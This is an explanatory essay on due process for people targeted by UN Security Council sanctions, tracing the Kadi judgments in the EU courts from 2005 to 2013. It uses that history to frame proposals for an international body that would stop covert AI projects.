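# Due process for targets of international enforcement: the Kadi case and proposed AI regimes

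## Security Council terrorist listings and the idea of an AI enforcement body

Due process gives a person facing action by a public authority the right to learn of the accusation, answer it, and have someone other than the accuser decide. National legal systems have long required it of their own officials. Whether international bodies also owe it became a practical question after 1999, when the United Nations Security Council began to freeze the assets of people and organisations that it linked to the Taliban and Al-Qaida. For several years, the people it named had no notice, hearing or appeal. One of them, the Saudi businessman Yassin Abdullah Kadi, sued in the courts of the European Union, and his litigation, which ran until 2013, became the leading case on the subject.

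Proposals for an AI treaty raise the same question. Some researchers who regard advanced AI as a danger to everyone want a treaty that restricts its development, and such a treaty needs a way to stop projects that secretly break the rules. Whoever held that power would act quickly, on intelligence, against people who might turn out to be innocent, much as the Security Council's sanctions committee did in 2001.

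### The Council's powers under the Charter

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, non-procedural decisions need nine votes and the concurrence of the permanent members, so each of the five has a veto.

The Council's coercive powers come from Chapter VII of the Charter. Under Article 39, it determines whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, which leaves the Council wide latitude. Before ordering measures, it may call on the parties to take interim steps under Article 40, "without prejudice to the rights, claims, or position of the parties concerned". Article 41 allows it to order measures short of armed force,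 such as cutting economic relations, transport links and communications. If it considers those measures inadequate, it may use air, sea or land forces under Article 42.

Two further articles give these decisions their force inside national legal systems. In Article 25, the member states agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 103, a state's duties under the Charter prevail over any conflicting duties under other treaties. If a government has signed a human rights treaty that guarantees a fair hearing, and the Council orders it to freeze somebody's bank account without one, then on a plain reading of Article 103 the government must freeze the account.

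Article 24 of the Charter requires the Council to act in accordance with the organisation's purposes, which include respect for human rights. But no article sets up a procedure for a court to annul a Council decision for violating human rights. The drafters also expected disputes to be between states. Under Article 32, the Council must invite a state that is party to a dispute before it to join the discussion, without a vote, even if that state is not a UN member. No article extends a similar invitation to private persons, which became important once the Council began to put them on a list.

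### How listing worked from 1999 to 2006

Almost by accident, the Security Council's sanctions changed from a way to put pressure on a regime into a list of private persons and organisations anywhere in the world. Resolution 1267, adopted in October 1999, was aimed at the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan and sheltered Osama bin Laden. Through this resolution and another in December 2000, the Council made states freeze the funds of the Taliban and their associates, and it set up a committee to draw up the list of names (Tridimas 2009, *Terrorism and the ECJ*). After the Taliban government fell, the Council kept the freeze and, through two more resolutions in 2002, redirected it at bin Laden, Al-Qaida and the Taliban, who no longer governed anything.

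The 1267 Committee kept that list. All fifteen members of the Council sit on it, usually represented by diplomats. Adding a name to the list is called listing, and removing one is called delisting. States and regional organisations could propose names. In the early years the Committee often received little more than a name and some identifying details, but the Council later required each proposal to include a statement of case setting out the grounds. The chair then circulated the proposal. Under the Committee's guidelines, the name went on the list unless a member objected within 48 hours, a period extended to five working days in late 2005.

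The Committee called this consensus, and *Kadi & Al Barakaat v. Council of the EU & EC Commission*, a 2008 note from the American Society of International Law, uses the same word for decisions on listing and removal. In practice, consensus meant that no delegation objected. A delegation that had no information about the person, and two days to find some, counted as agreeing if it did not object, and nobody heard from the person at any point.

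The list had no direct effect on a bank in Stockholm or Milan. States had to give effect to it through their own law, and in the European Union the Council of the EU did so through a regulation that listed the names in an annex. Tridimas notes that the EU amended the regulation each time the Committee changed its list. The Kadi litigation depended on this implementing measure because a European court can annul an EU regulation but not the UN list.

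An asset freeze binds everyone who deals with the listed person. Banks must block the accounts, and an employer who pays wages or a tenant who pays rent risks breaking the law. From January 2002, states also had to refuse entry or transit to listed people other than their own nationals. In December 2002, more than a year after Mr Kadi was listed, the Council's Resolution 1452 exempted money needed for basic living expenses from the freeze.

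The case of Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman with Italian and Egyptian nationality, shows how far that could go. He lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. Once the Swiss authorities applied the ban to him, he could not lawfully leave Campione, and his dispute with Switzerland later reached the European Court of Human Rights. Swiss prosecutors dropped their investigation of him in 2005, but his name stayed on the list until 2009.

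Getting off the list was harder than getting on it. According to ASIL, there was at first no procedure for challenging a wrongful entry. The Committee then adopted guidelines that let a listed person petition the state where they lived or held citizenship. That government could take the matter up with the state that had proposed the name, and could then put a request to the Committee. The procedure relied on governments because the Committee was a body of states dealing with states, and because international law has long treated a wrong done to an individual abroad as a claim belonging to that individual's government. Since a government may decline to press such a claim, a person whose own government distrusted them, or did not want a dispute with the country behind the listing, had no way to pursue removal. In Mr Nada's case, Italy or Egypt could have applied, but Switzerland, whose border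 confined him, had no standing to do so.

Even if a government was willing to help, removal required consensus, so a single objection could block it, including one from the state that had made the accusation. The Council began to loosen this system in December 2006, when it opened an office in the UN Secretariat, called the "focal point", that listed people could write to directly.

### The parts of due process

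Five parts of due process recur in the arguments over listing, and the Committee's early practice fell short on all of them.

*Notice* means that the authority tells the person it has acted, or is about to. Before 2006 the Council only encouraged states to inform the people on the list, and some learned from their bank that they were listed. *Reasons* are an explanation specific enough for the person to contradict. An alleged payment on a given date to a particular account qualifies, but "associated with Al-Qaida" does not, because nobody can disprove it. The statement of case might have contained such details, but it went to the Committee's members and the person never saw it.

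A *hearing* is an opportunity to answer an accusation, in writing or in person, before someone who must consider the answer. It is of little use without reasons, since a person who does not know the allegation can only protest their good character. An *impartial decision* is one made by someone with no stake in the accusation, but a Council member that proposed a name also took part in deciding on it. A *remedy* is what follows if the person turns out to be right, such as removal from the list, return of the property, and perhaps payment for the loss. A court that can annul a measure offers a stronger remedy than a reviewer who can only recommend that someone else lift it.

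Any of these can come before the measure or after it. There is a good argument against reviewing an asset freeze in advance, because a suspect with a week's warning will empty the account. Critics of the 1267 Committee have therefore concentrated on what should follow the freeze. Later review works tolerably well for a measure that can be undone. Frozen money can be released, although that will not revive a business that collapsed in the meantime.

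The type of target also matters. A state under sanctions has diplomats, probably some allies, possibly a veto, and at least a seat in the discussion under Article 32. An individual or a company has none of these, but can often sue in a national or regional court, as Mr Kadi did. The listing regime fit neither case well, since the Council's orders bound states but harmed people who had no part in the proceedings.

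### What a body against covert AI projects would do

A covert AI project is AI development that its operators hide from monitoring under an international agreement, or carry on although the agreement forbids it. A body charged with stopping such projects would have to gather reports from inspectors and national intelligence services, judge whether they prove a violation, and then order, authorise or carry out a disabling measure, meaning any act that stops the project. Such measures could range from an instruction to switch the computers off, through seizure of the equipment and sabotage, to a military strike, which is roughly the range covered by Articles 41 and 42 of the UN Charter. The agreement's design determines who acts. In the example treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, the states parties themselves carry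 out these measures, which the treaty calls Protective Actions.

An AI enforcement body would face some of the same difficulties as the 1267 Committee. Its evidence would come largely from intelligence services that do not want to reveal how they got it, and a suspect with advance warning could move equipment or copy files. Other difficulties would be new. A freeze applies to one person's property, but action against a data centre could affect thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the suspected project. A military strike could not be reversed. It would also be harder to separate private targets from state ones, because a company's facility stands on some government's territory, and that government may be complicit or unaware.

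An episode from June 2026 shows the problem on a small scale. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes how the US government, worried by a report that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards, directed the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody for 18 days. It was unclear what evidence lay behind the directive and how anyone could have had it reviewed. Although a national government was dealing with a compliant company under its own jurisdiction, the measure affected far more people than intended.

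### Whether any such body exists

As of December 2026, no international body has the power to disable an AI project, and there is no public sign that governments are negotiating to create one.

The talks that come closest, at least in who is taking part, are those between the United States and China. The two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they announced that the dialogue would continue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The texts nearly match, though the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's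 preferred name for AI. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of this involves inspections or enforcement. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, gives 27 November as the date for the next round.

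Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that month that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes Trump telling Asia-Pacific leaders on the same trip that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology and "won't allow that to happen". Because Article 27 gives the United States a veto, that position alone would be enough to keep the Security Council from creating an enforcement body for AI. A group of states could still create one by treaty, but it would lack the backing of Articles 25 and 103.

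In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established two institutions for AI, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their task as assessing evidence and building agreement. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He was asking them to start talks, and he leaves office at the end of December. The only penalty in the reports of that summit came from the French president, Emmanuel Macron, who argued by video that companies should have to accept a set of AI security principles in return for access to markets (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety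 Framework*). The General Assembly has an informal meeting on AI on 15 December, and the Global Dialogue meets next in May 2027. According to Biometric Update, it is still unsettled who would have the power to enforce any rules.

Agreement on an AI enforcement body could take a long time, judging by the talks on autonomous weapons that states have held in Geneva for more than a decade. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 states agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord but made no commitment to binding rules. Those talks concern how armies use a weapon. An agreement to let outsiders shut down a country's computers would presumably be harder to reach.

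Arguments about how to check an AI enforcement body draw on the record of Security Council sanctions and fall into three camps. Some hold that the body's decisions should not be open to appeal, because a body responsible for dealing with urgent threats to everyone cannot wait for litigation and loses its authority if each country's judges can undo its orders. Others would let outside courts review the measures that carry out those decisions for as long as the body itself does not adequately protect rights. Germany's constitutional court set the same condition for European law in 1974, as Isiksel recounts in *Fundamental rights in the EU after Kadi and Al Barakaat*. A third group would place an independent reviewer inside the institution, similar to the office of Ombudsperson, which the Security Council created in 2009 to examine requests for delisting.

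## The Kadi judgments, 2005 to 2013

### The listings and the lawsuit

On 12 October 2001, a month after the attacks on New York and Washington, the sanctions office of the US Treasury designated Mr Kadi a global terrorist. At the request of the United States, the 1267 Committee listed him on 17 October, according to the later judgments, though the Court of First Instance's *Kadi v Council and Commission* (2005) gives the date as 19 October. On 19 October, a week after the US designation, the European Commission, the EU's executive, added his name to the annex of the regulation that carried out the Committee's decisions. Banks across the EU then had to block his accounts, and the EU gave him no reasons.

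A few weeks later, on 9 November, the Committee also listed Al Barakaat International Foundation, based in the Stockholm suburb of Spånga, and the Commission followed on 12 November. The foundation had links to a money-transfer business that many Somalis abroad used to send funds home.

Mr Kadi sued on 18 December 2001 in the Court of First Instance, the lower of the EU's two main courts (renamed the General Court in 2009). He asked it to annul the regulation as far as it concerned him. He argued that the EU had never heard his side, had interfered disproportionately with his property and had left him no effective way to challenge the freeze before a judge. Al Barakaat brought its own action. In May 2002 the Council of the EU replaced the regulation with a new one, No 881/2002, and both claimants redirected their cases against it. In 2007 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held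 in another case that officials could not record a property sale in the land register if one of the buyers was listed, because the new regulation banned making economic resources available to listed people.

Al Barakaat also argued that the EU had no power to impose such sanctions. The EU treaty of the time allowed economic measures against foreign countries, and once the Taliban had fallen, the people on the list were no longer linked to any foreign government. Both courts accepted that the Council of the EU could use a general treaty clause meant for cases where its specific powers fell short, so only the claim about rights remained.

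### 2005: no ordinary review

The Court of First Instance dismissed both cases on 21 September 2005, nearly four years after Mr Kadi sued. It held that it could not review whether the freeze respected fundamental rights under EU law. The Court of Justice later quoted this reasoning at length in its 2008 judgment, which NYU Law School's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2008* (2008) reproduces.

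The argument began with Articles 25 and 103 of the UN Charter, which put the Security Council's decisions ahead of member states' duties under other treaties, including the EU's own. The EU is not a member of the UN, so the Charter does not bind it directly. But the court held that the EU had to comply because it had taken over powers that the member states had exercised subject to the Charter, and had taken on the Charter's obligations with those powers.

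The case then depended on how little choice the EU had. Once the Committee had named Mr Kadi, the EU could neither leave him off its own list nor look into the facts. Ruling that the regulation violated his rights would therefore have meant ruling that the Security Council had violated them, which the court held no EU court had the authority to do. According to a press summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Charter is a treaty with primacy over EU law.

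The court allowed one exception, for peremptory norms (*jus cogens*), the small number of rules in international law that no state may set aside, even by agreement. The prohibitions of torture and genocide are the usual examples. The court reasoned that these norms also bind the Security Council, so a resolution that conflicted with one would bind nobody. It could therefore check, "highly exceptionally", whether the Security Council had respected them.

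Mr Kadi's claims failed this test on every point. On property, the court noted that the freeze was temporary, left him the owner of his money and allowed exceptions for living expenses. It added that the Security Council reviewed the sanctions every 12 to 18 months, although those reviews concerned the system as a whole, not his own listing. On the right to be heard, it held that a hearing before the EU institutions would have been pointless because they could not have changed the outcome. It held that he had no right to a hearing before the Committee either, and it saw nothing improper in his having to rely on his government to present his case there.

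The Court of First Instance found that there was "no judicial remedy available to the applicant", since the Security Council had not set up an independent court to hear complaints about the Committee. It held that this gap did not violate a peremptory norm, because Mr Kadi's interest in a court hearing did not outweigh the public interest in peace and security. The reasoning is consistent, but it left the EU able to hear Mr Kadi without the power to decide his case, and the Committee, which had that power, would not hear him.

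Both sides objected to the exception for peremptory norms. Mr Kadi argued on appeal that if Security Council resolutions were beyond judicial review, there was no reason to make an exception for some rules of international law. France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom agreed that the exception was inconsistent, but they wanted the court to remove it and not review the resolutions at all. They also pointed out that the rights to property and to a fair hearing have recognised limits, whereas a peremptory norm by definition has none. The United Kingdom appealed specifically to have that part of the judgment struck out.

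### January 2008: the Advocate General's advice

Before the Court of Justice decides an important case, one of its Advocates General publishes an independent opinion, which the judges are free to reject. Miguel Poiares Maduro gave his opinion on Mr Kadi's appeal on 16 January 2008, and on Al Barakaat's a week later. He advised the Court to set aside the 2005 judgments and annul the regulation as it applied to the two appellants.

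In his view, the EU's own constitutional principles determine how international obligations take effect within it, so a duty under the UN Charter could not remove the EU's protection of fundamental rights. He rejected the argument that the fight against terrorism called for more restraint from judges. Governments under public pressure, he argued, are tempted to calm the fears of the many at the expense of the rights of a few, and that is when courts are most needed. He also suggested that the EU might have been released from its duty to provide its own review if an independent UN tribunal had offered genuine and effective review, but no such tribunal existed.

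### September 2008: reviewing the regulation and leaving the resolution alone

On 3 September 2008 the Court of Justice set aside both 2005 judgments and annulled the regulation in so far as it concerned Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat. The lower court had treated the regulation and the Security Council resolution behind it as inseparable, but the Court of Justice considered them separately. It held that it had no jurisdiction over the resolution, even to test it against peremptory norms, as the lower court had done. But the regulation was an EU act, and under the EU treaty every EU act must respect fundamental rights to be lawful. An international agreement could not change that. The EU courts therefore had to ensure "in principle the full review" of EU acts, including those that carried out Security Council decisions.

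The Court rejected the argument that the UN Charter takes precedence. It reasoned that even if the Charter formed part of EU law, it would rank above ordinary legislation but below the treaty's basic principles, which include fundamental rights. The Court also held that annulling the regulation would not challenge the resolution's primacy in international law, and noted that the Charter leaves each UN member free to choose how to give effect to resolutions in its own legal system.

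Some governments cited a 2007 decision in which the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, declined to examine acts of UN-mandated operations. The Court of Justice replied that those acts were attributable to the UN, whereas the regulation was the EU's own. It also rejected the Commission's argument that it should not intervene as long as the UN gave listed people an acceptable opportunity to be heard. The Court found that the UN procedure was still essentially diplomatic, even with the focal point in place. The applicant could take no part in it, every Committee member had a veto, and the Committee did not have to give its reasons for keeping someone on the list.

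After settling that it could review the regulation, the Court found three violations.

The first concerned the *rights of the defence*, which include the right to be heard. The EU did not have to warn Mr Kadi before first listing him, because a freeze depends on surprise. But it had to tell him the grounds when it listed him or as soon as possible afterwards. It never did, and neither the regulation nor the foreign-policy decision behind it contained any procedure for doing so. The Court accepted that security might justify keeping some material from him, but not that a measure escapes all review once an authority invokes national security.

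The lack of information also violated Mr Kadi's right to *effective judicial protection*. He could not contest evidence he had never seen, and the Court could not examine it because the Council of the EU had produced none. The Council maintained that the EU courts had no power to review such evidence.

On *property*, the Court accepted that freezing the assets of people linked to Al-Qaida was not in itself disproportionate, given the importance of the aim and the exceptions for living expenses. But it found that the EU had violated Mr Kadi's rights by keeping all his property frozen since October 2001 without ever giving him a reasonable opportunity to put his case to the authorities.

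The Court nevertheless kept the freeze in force for up to three months, within which the EU had to repair the procedure. It reasoned that an immediate annulment would let Kadi and Al Barakaat move their money before the EU could pass a new measure. It also noted that it had found fault only with the procedure, so the freeze might still prove justified on the merits.

### The summary of reasons and the renewed listing

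A Security Council resolution of June 2008 had required the Committee to publish a narrative summary of its reasons for each name on the list. On 21 October 2008 the Committee's chairman sent the summary on Mr Kadi to France's ambassador to the UN and authorised its release to Mr Kadi. The Commission received it the next day, forwarded it to him at once and gave him until 10 November to comment. It was the first statement of the case against him that the EU had sent him, seven years after his listing.

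Mr Kadi replied on the last day. He denied the allegations and attached evidence, including documents intended to show that the authorities in Switzerland, Turkey and Albania had dropped criminal inquiries into him. He also asked for the evidence behind the summary. On 28 November the Commission adopted a new regulation, its 101st amendment to the list, which kept him on it. In the preamble, the Commission said it had carefully considered his comments and found the listing justified by his association with Al-Qaida. It did not reply to his comments until 8 December. The regulation took effect on 3 December, as the three months ran out, and applied retroactively from May 2002, so in law the freeze had never lapsed.

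Kadi sued again in February 2009, and on 30 September 2010 the General Court annulled the new regulation as it applied to him. Carter-Ruck's *Sheikh Yassin Abdullah Kadi Press Release 18 July 2013* (2013) describes the court's review as full and rigorous, extending to the evidence. The General Court held that as long as the Committee's procedure clearly failed to offer effective judicial protection, the EU courts had to indirectly examine the Committee's findings and the evidence for them. It also considered that the freeze had by then affected him for almost ten years.

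On that basis the General Court found that the Commission had respected Kadi's rights only "in a purely formal and superficial sense". The Commission had considered itself strictly bound by the Committee's findings and had never seriously considered that his evidence might prove them wrong. It had also refused him access to the evidence against him. The court found the summary too vague to answer, citing the allegation that people "may have" met at a bank in which he held shares to plan an attack.

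This judgment did not release his money either, because the General Court's annulment of a regulation takes effect only after the time for an appeal has expired or an appeal has failed. The Commission, the Council of the EU and the United Kingdom appealed, and thirteen other member states supported them, so just over half of the EU's 27 members were now opposing him. They argued that judges should intervene only if an institution had made a manifest error, and that the institutions could not hand over evidence they did not have. They also cited improvements at the UN, especially the new office of Ombudsperson.

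On 5 October 2012, after the Ombudsperson had examined his request, the Committee took Mr Kadi off its list, and the EU removed him from its own within days. His assets had been frozen for almost eleven years. He had already won two judgments, but the freeze ended only after the Committee that had listed him decided to remove him.

### July 2013: the standard of review

The Court of Justice of the European Union still heard the appeals, eleven days after the delisting. A delisting ends a measure only for the future, whereas an annulment removes it as if it had never existed. The Court explained in *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013) that an annulment can restore a person's reputation and so make up for some of the harm. On 18 July 2013 it dismissed the appeals and upheld the annulment, but replaced the General Court's reasons with its own.

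Advocate General Yves Bot had recommended a much lighter form of review and advised the Court to rule against Mr Kadi. The judges did not follow him, as European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) notes. They set out separate duties for the Commission and the courts.

The Commission must send the person at least the Committee's summary of reasons and give them an effective opportunity to respond. It must then examine carefully and impartially whether the reasons are well founded in light of that response. If it needs more information, it should consider asking the Committee and, through the Committee, the state that proposed the name. The disclosure and the opportunity to respond can come after a first listing, but must come before a decision to keep someone on the list.

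*How detailed the reasons must be.* The statement of reasons must identify "the individual, specific and concrete reasons" for the measure. Belonging to a suspect category is not enough. In applying this rule, the Court looked for details that the person could investigate and dispute, such as the name of an organisation, the person's role in it and the time of the alleged conduct. The reasons may rest on suspicion, so the words "may have" do not make an allegation too vague. The Commission does not have to answer every point the person makes.

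If the person challenges a listing in court, the authority must show that its reasons are well founded, and the person does not have to disprove them. The judges must verify that the decision has "a sufficiently solid factual basis", not only that the allegations would justify a freeze if true. They can ask the authority for information or evidence, including confidential material. The authority need not produce everything, but what it produces must support the allegations.

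The Security Council's resolutions do not oblige the Committee to give the EU anything beyond the summary, so the Commission may have nothing more to produce. The court then decides the case from the summary, the person's reply and evidence, and the Commission's answer to the reply. If that material does not establish an allegation, the court disregards the allegation. The Commission therefore does not violate the person's rights just because it lacks the evidence, but it will probably lose the case.

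The authority cannot use secrecy as a reason to keep material from the court, but secrecy may justify withholding it from the person. The judges decide whether it does. If withholding is not justified and the authority still refuses disclosure, they ignore the withheld material. If it is justified, they look for a compromise, such as a summary, and consider how far the person's inability to respond weakens the evidence. The EU courts adopted detailed procedures for such material only later.

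A listing stands if at least one reason is sufficiently detailed, has adequate factual support and would justify the freeze on its own, even if all the other reasons fail. The Court based this rule on the preventive nature of the measure. A freeze is the same whether a person has one proven link to a terrorist group or five, whereas the number of proven charges in a criminal trial affects the sentence. The rule helps the authority considerably, since its summary can contain several weak allegations as long as one reason is good.

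### The five allegations against Mr Kadi

The General Court had rejected the summary as a whole. The Court of Justice held that this was wrong and that judges must examine each reason separately. It found that only one of the five reasons was too vague and that the others failed for lack of evidence.

The vague allegation concerned Albania, where the Committee said Mr Kadi had owned several firms that passed money to extremists or put extremists in charge of the firms' funds. It also said bin Laden had provided working capital for four or five of the firms. The summary did not name the firms or the extremists and gave no dates, so Mr Kadi could hardly have rebutted the allegation without accounting for every business he had ever had in the country. The Court did not examine whether the allegation was true.

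The next allegation concerned the Muwafaq Foundation, a charity of which Mr Kadi was a founding trustee. The Committee alleged that the foundation had operated under the forerunner of Al-Qaida, an organisation co-founded by bin Laden, and had joined Al-Qaida in 2001. The allegation was specific enough because it identified the charity, his role and the alleged connection. Mr Kadi admitted that he was a trustee, but produced the foundation's constitution to show that its purposes were humanitarian, and other documents to show that it had ceased operations by 1998 at the latest. The Commission replied that an inactive foundation still existed in law and could have joined Al-Qaida. That was possible, but nobody had produced any evidence that it had happened, so the Court rejected the allegation.

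The Committee also relied on Mr Kadi's hiring of Shafiq Al-Ayadi in 1992 to run the foundation's European offices. He had done so on the recommendation of Wa'el Julaidan, whom the Committee described as a financier of Al-Qaida. Al-Ayadi was allegedly working under agreements with bin Laden at the time. Mr Kadi did not dispute the appointment, but replied that the foundation was helping refugees from the wars in Bosnia and Croatia, that he had no reason in 1992 to suspect either man, and that the UN had listed them only in 2001 and 2002. The Commission answered that the three men's contacts showed a single network, and that what Mr Kadi knew was irrelevant.

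This was the Committee's strongest allegation. The Court accepted that it might have been enough to justify the original listing in 2002, but not to justify keeping him on the list in 2008, sixteen years after the appointment, without further evidence. An authority that wants to maintain a freeze for years therefore has to keep its case up to date.

Another allegation rested on a statement reportedly made in 1995 by Talad Fuad Kassem, the leader of an Egyptian militant group, that the Muwafaq Foundation gave money and supplies to a battalion of foreign fighters in Bosnia. The Committee added that the foundation had helped to smuggle weapons there from Albania. Mr Kadi denied knowing Kassem or supporting the fighters. The Commission considered it irrelevant whether the two men had known each other. The Court gave the statement no weight because it had no information to judge whether Kassem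 had made it or whether it was accurate.

The last allegation was about Depositna Banka, a Sarajevo bank in which Mr Kadi was a major shareholder. According to the Committee, people may have met there to plan an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia. The General Court had found this allegation too vague, but the Court of Justice disagreed because the allegation specified the bank and the kind of attack. Mr Kadi replied that he had invested for commercial reasons after the 1995 peace agreement. He cited auditors' reports and an analysis commissioned by a Swiss magistrate, and claimed that none of them suggested the bank had financed terrorism. He also said the Saudi authorities had never questioned him about the matter. The Commission offered no evidence that any planning had taken place, so this allegation failed too.

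In its December 2008 letter, the Commission described both Kassem's statement and the story about the bank as "partial corroboration" that Mr Kadi used his position for purposes other than ordinary business. But an unproven allegation cannot corroborate another, and the Commission had no evidence for either beyond the summary.

European Sanctions considers that the Court of Justice may have gone further than the General Court towards reviewing the basis of the UN's decision. The General Court objected mainly to non-disclosure, which an authority could cure by handing over its file. The Court of Justice asked whether there was any proof of the allegations, and the Commission could not provide any because it had none in its file.

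### What the judgments left open

The Court of Justice did not have to decide in either judgment what a government should do if the UN Charter requires a freeze and EU law forbids it. In the 2013 appeals the Council of the EU, supported by Ireland and Italy, complained that this conflict put states in an impossible position. The Court answered that its rulings did not affect the Security Council resolution's primacy in international law. That answer defines the Court's jurisdiction, but it does not help a government that has to obey both. States never had to choose, because in 2008 the Court gave the EU three months to pass a new regulation, and by 2013 the UN Sanctions Committee had delisted Kadi. If he had still been on the UN list when the Court ruled in July 2013, the member states would have had to violate either the judgment or Article 25 of the UN Charter.

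It also remained unclear whether better UN procedures could ever persuade the EU courts to defer. Advocate General Maduro had thought that an independent tribunal might. In 2008 the Court held that the existing procedure could not justify general immunity from review. In 2013 it held that even the improved procedure did not guarantee effective judicial protection, but it did not specify what would.

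The Court also did not say clearly how strong the proof had to be. A "sufficiently solid factual basis" must require more than a bare suspicion and less than the proof needed for a criminal conviction, but the Court did not choose between, for example, reasonable grounds for suspicion and a balance of probabilities. It did not need to in 2013, because it had no evidence before it. Mr Kadi had asked only for annulment and his legal costs in these cases, so the courts did not decide whether he was owed compensation for the years his funds were frozen.

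No EU court decided whether Kadi had ever supported terrorism. The 2008 judgment concerned procedure and left open the possibility that the freeze was justified. In 2013 the Court held that, on the material before it, none of the Committee's allegations justified a freeze by the EU. That material did not include whatever the United States had shown the Committee in 2001. A federal court in Washington had upheld his separate American listing in March 2012, applying a more deferential test to a record that included classified material. The US Treasury removed him from its list in November 2014.

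## The view that enforcement decisions should not be open to appeal

The Court of First Instance largely accepted this view in 2005, but the Court of Justice rejected it in 2008. When the Commission, the Council of the EU and the United Kingdom appealed against Mr Kadi's second victory, the Council asked the judges to reconsider the 2008 ruling and treat the regulation as immune from review. Ireland, Spain and Italy supported the claim to immunity. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013) summarises the arguments on both sides.

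The Commission and the United Kingdom argued for very light review rather than immunity. All three appellants contrasted the 1267 list with a separate EU terrorist list, which rests on a Security Council resolution of September 2001 that lets states choose the names. The General Court had developed close review for that separate list. The appellants thought such review unsuitable for the 1267 list, because the EU institutions had far less discretion over it and far less access to the evidence.

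Some of the arguments came from France and the United Kingdom, two permanent members of the Security Council that took part in the case.

### One rule for every state

The UN Charter gives the Security Council the main responsibility for deciding what peace and security require. The Council of the EU argued that judges who refuse to give effect to the Security Council's decisions put the EU's institutions in the Security Council's place and endanger the "uniform, unconditional and immediate application" of resolutions. It added that states have a duty to carry out such measures in good faith and to help one another do so.

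Uniformity matters in practice because a freeze works only if the target cannot find a bank that will deal with them. A single large market that releases the money can undo what every other state has done. Tridimas accepts a version of this argument for the EU, writing that terrorist financing crosses borders and that coordinated action combats it much better than isolated national measures. He was comparing the EU with its member states, but the reasoning applies at least as well to the UN.

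The best-known scholarly criticism of the 2008 judgment concerns the Court's attitude to international law. In *The European Court of Justice and the International Legal Order After Kadi*, Gráinne de Búrca (2010) calls the Court's approach "robustly pluralist", meaning that it treated EU law and international law as separate systems, neither of which automatically takes precedence over the other. She considers this a sharp departure from the EU's traditional embrace of international law. She sees a risk in the lessons other courts may draw from it when enforcing Security Council resolutions, but she gives more weight to the damage it could do to the EU's image as an actor committed to international law and institutions.

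De Búrca compares the judgment's language with that of *Medellín v. Texas*, which the US Supreme Court decided in the same year. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of a group of Mexican prisoners whom the police had not told of their right to consular help. The Supreme Court held that this ruling did not bind American courts unless Congress passed legislation, and Texas executed José Medellín that August. Many Europeans who welcomed *Kadi* deplored *Medellín*, although in both cases a court put its own legal order ahead of an international obligation. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, two American law professors, made the comparison more harshly in the Wall Street Journal, calling Europe's commitment to international law "largely rhetorical".

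A court could accept this criticism and still protect Mr Kadi. The Court of Justice could have annulled the same regulation on the ground that international law itself, including the human rights purposes in the UN Charter, requires some kind of hearing. Courts elsewhere could share that reasoning. A court that relies only on its own constitution encourages other courts to do the same, and some constitutions protect things much less desirable than a fair hearing.

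Mr Kadi replied that reviewing an EU regulation does not affect the resolution's validity or the Charter's primacy. In *Kadi*, a comment on the judgment, d'Aspremont and Dopagne (2008) also thought the Court had merely restated an old division between legal orders, under which each decides how far to admit outside rules. That is an accurate account of how courts work, but it helps governments less, because under the law of treaties a state cannot cite its own law to excuse a breach.

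In practice uniformity survived, since the EU kept Mr Kadi's assets frozen until the 1267 Committee removed him from its list. In 2009 the Committee's Monitoring Team, a group of expert advisers, even thought that courts such as the Court of Justice could help to strengthen the sanctions regime. Tridimas also mentions a less respectable advantage of making these decisions at a higher level, which is that national governments avoid awkward questions at home and can blame the EU. Because the UN sits above the EU, they can also shift the blame to the 1267 Committee, which gives nobody a hearing.

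### Prevention and punishment

The appellants also objected to the General Court's suggestion that a freeze of almost ten years had become equivalent to a criminal penalty. They argued that a penalty punishes an objectively established past offence, whereas a freeze guards against a present or future threat. They added that the freeze was temporary and allowed exceptions.

This argument is serious because authorities often restrict people without proving them guilty. A health officer can quarantine a traveller who may turn out to be healthy. If officials first had to meet a criminal standard of proof, they could not prevent much harm.

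But quarantine ends after some days or a negative test, and the freeze on Mr Kadi's assets had no end date. He argued that its length and scope had made it punitive, whatever its original purpose. The Court of Justice accepted that the freeze was preventive, but insisted on proper review because of its effect on his working life, family and reputation. The freeze's preventive status affected only how much the authority had to prove, since one good reason could sustain the listing.

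Preventive sanctions also depend on facts about the past. The Committee feared that Mr Kadi would support terrorism, but its allegations were about past conduct by him or his associates, mostly in the 1990s. A judge can examine whether that conduct took place and still leave the prediction to the Committee.

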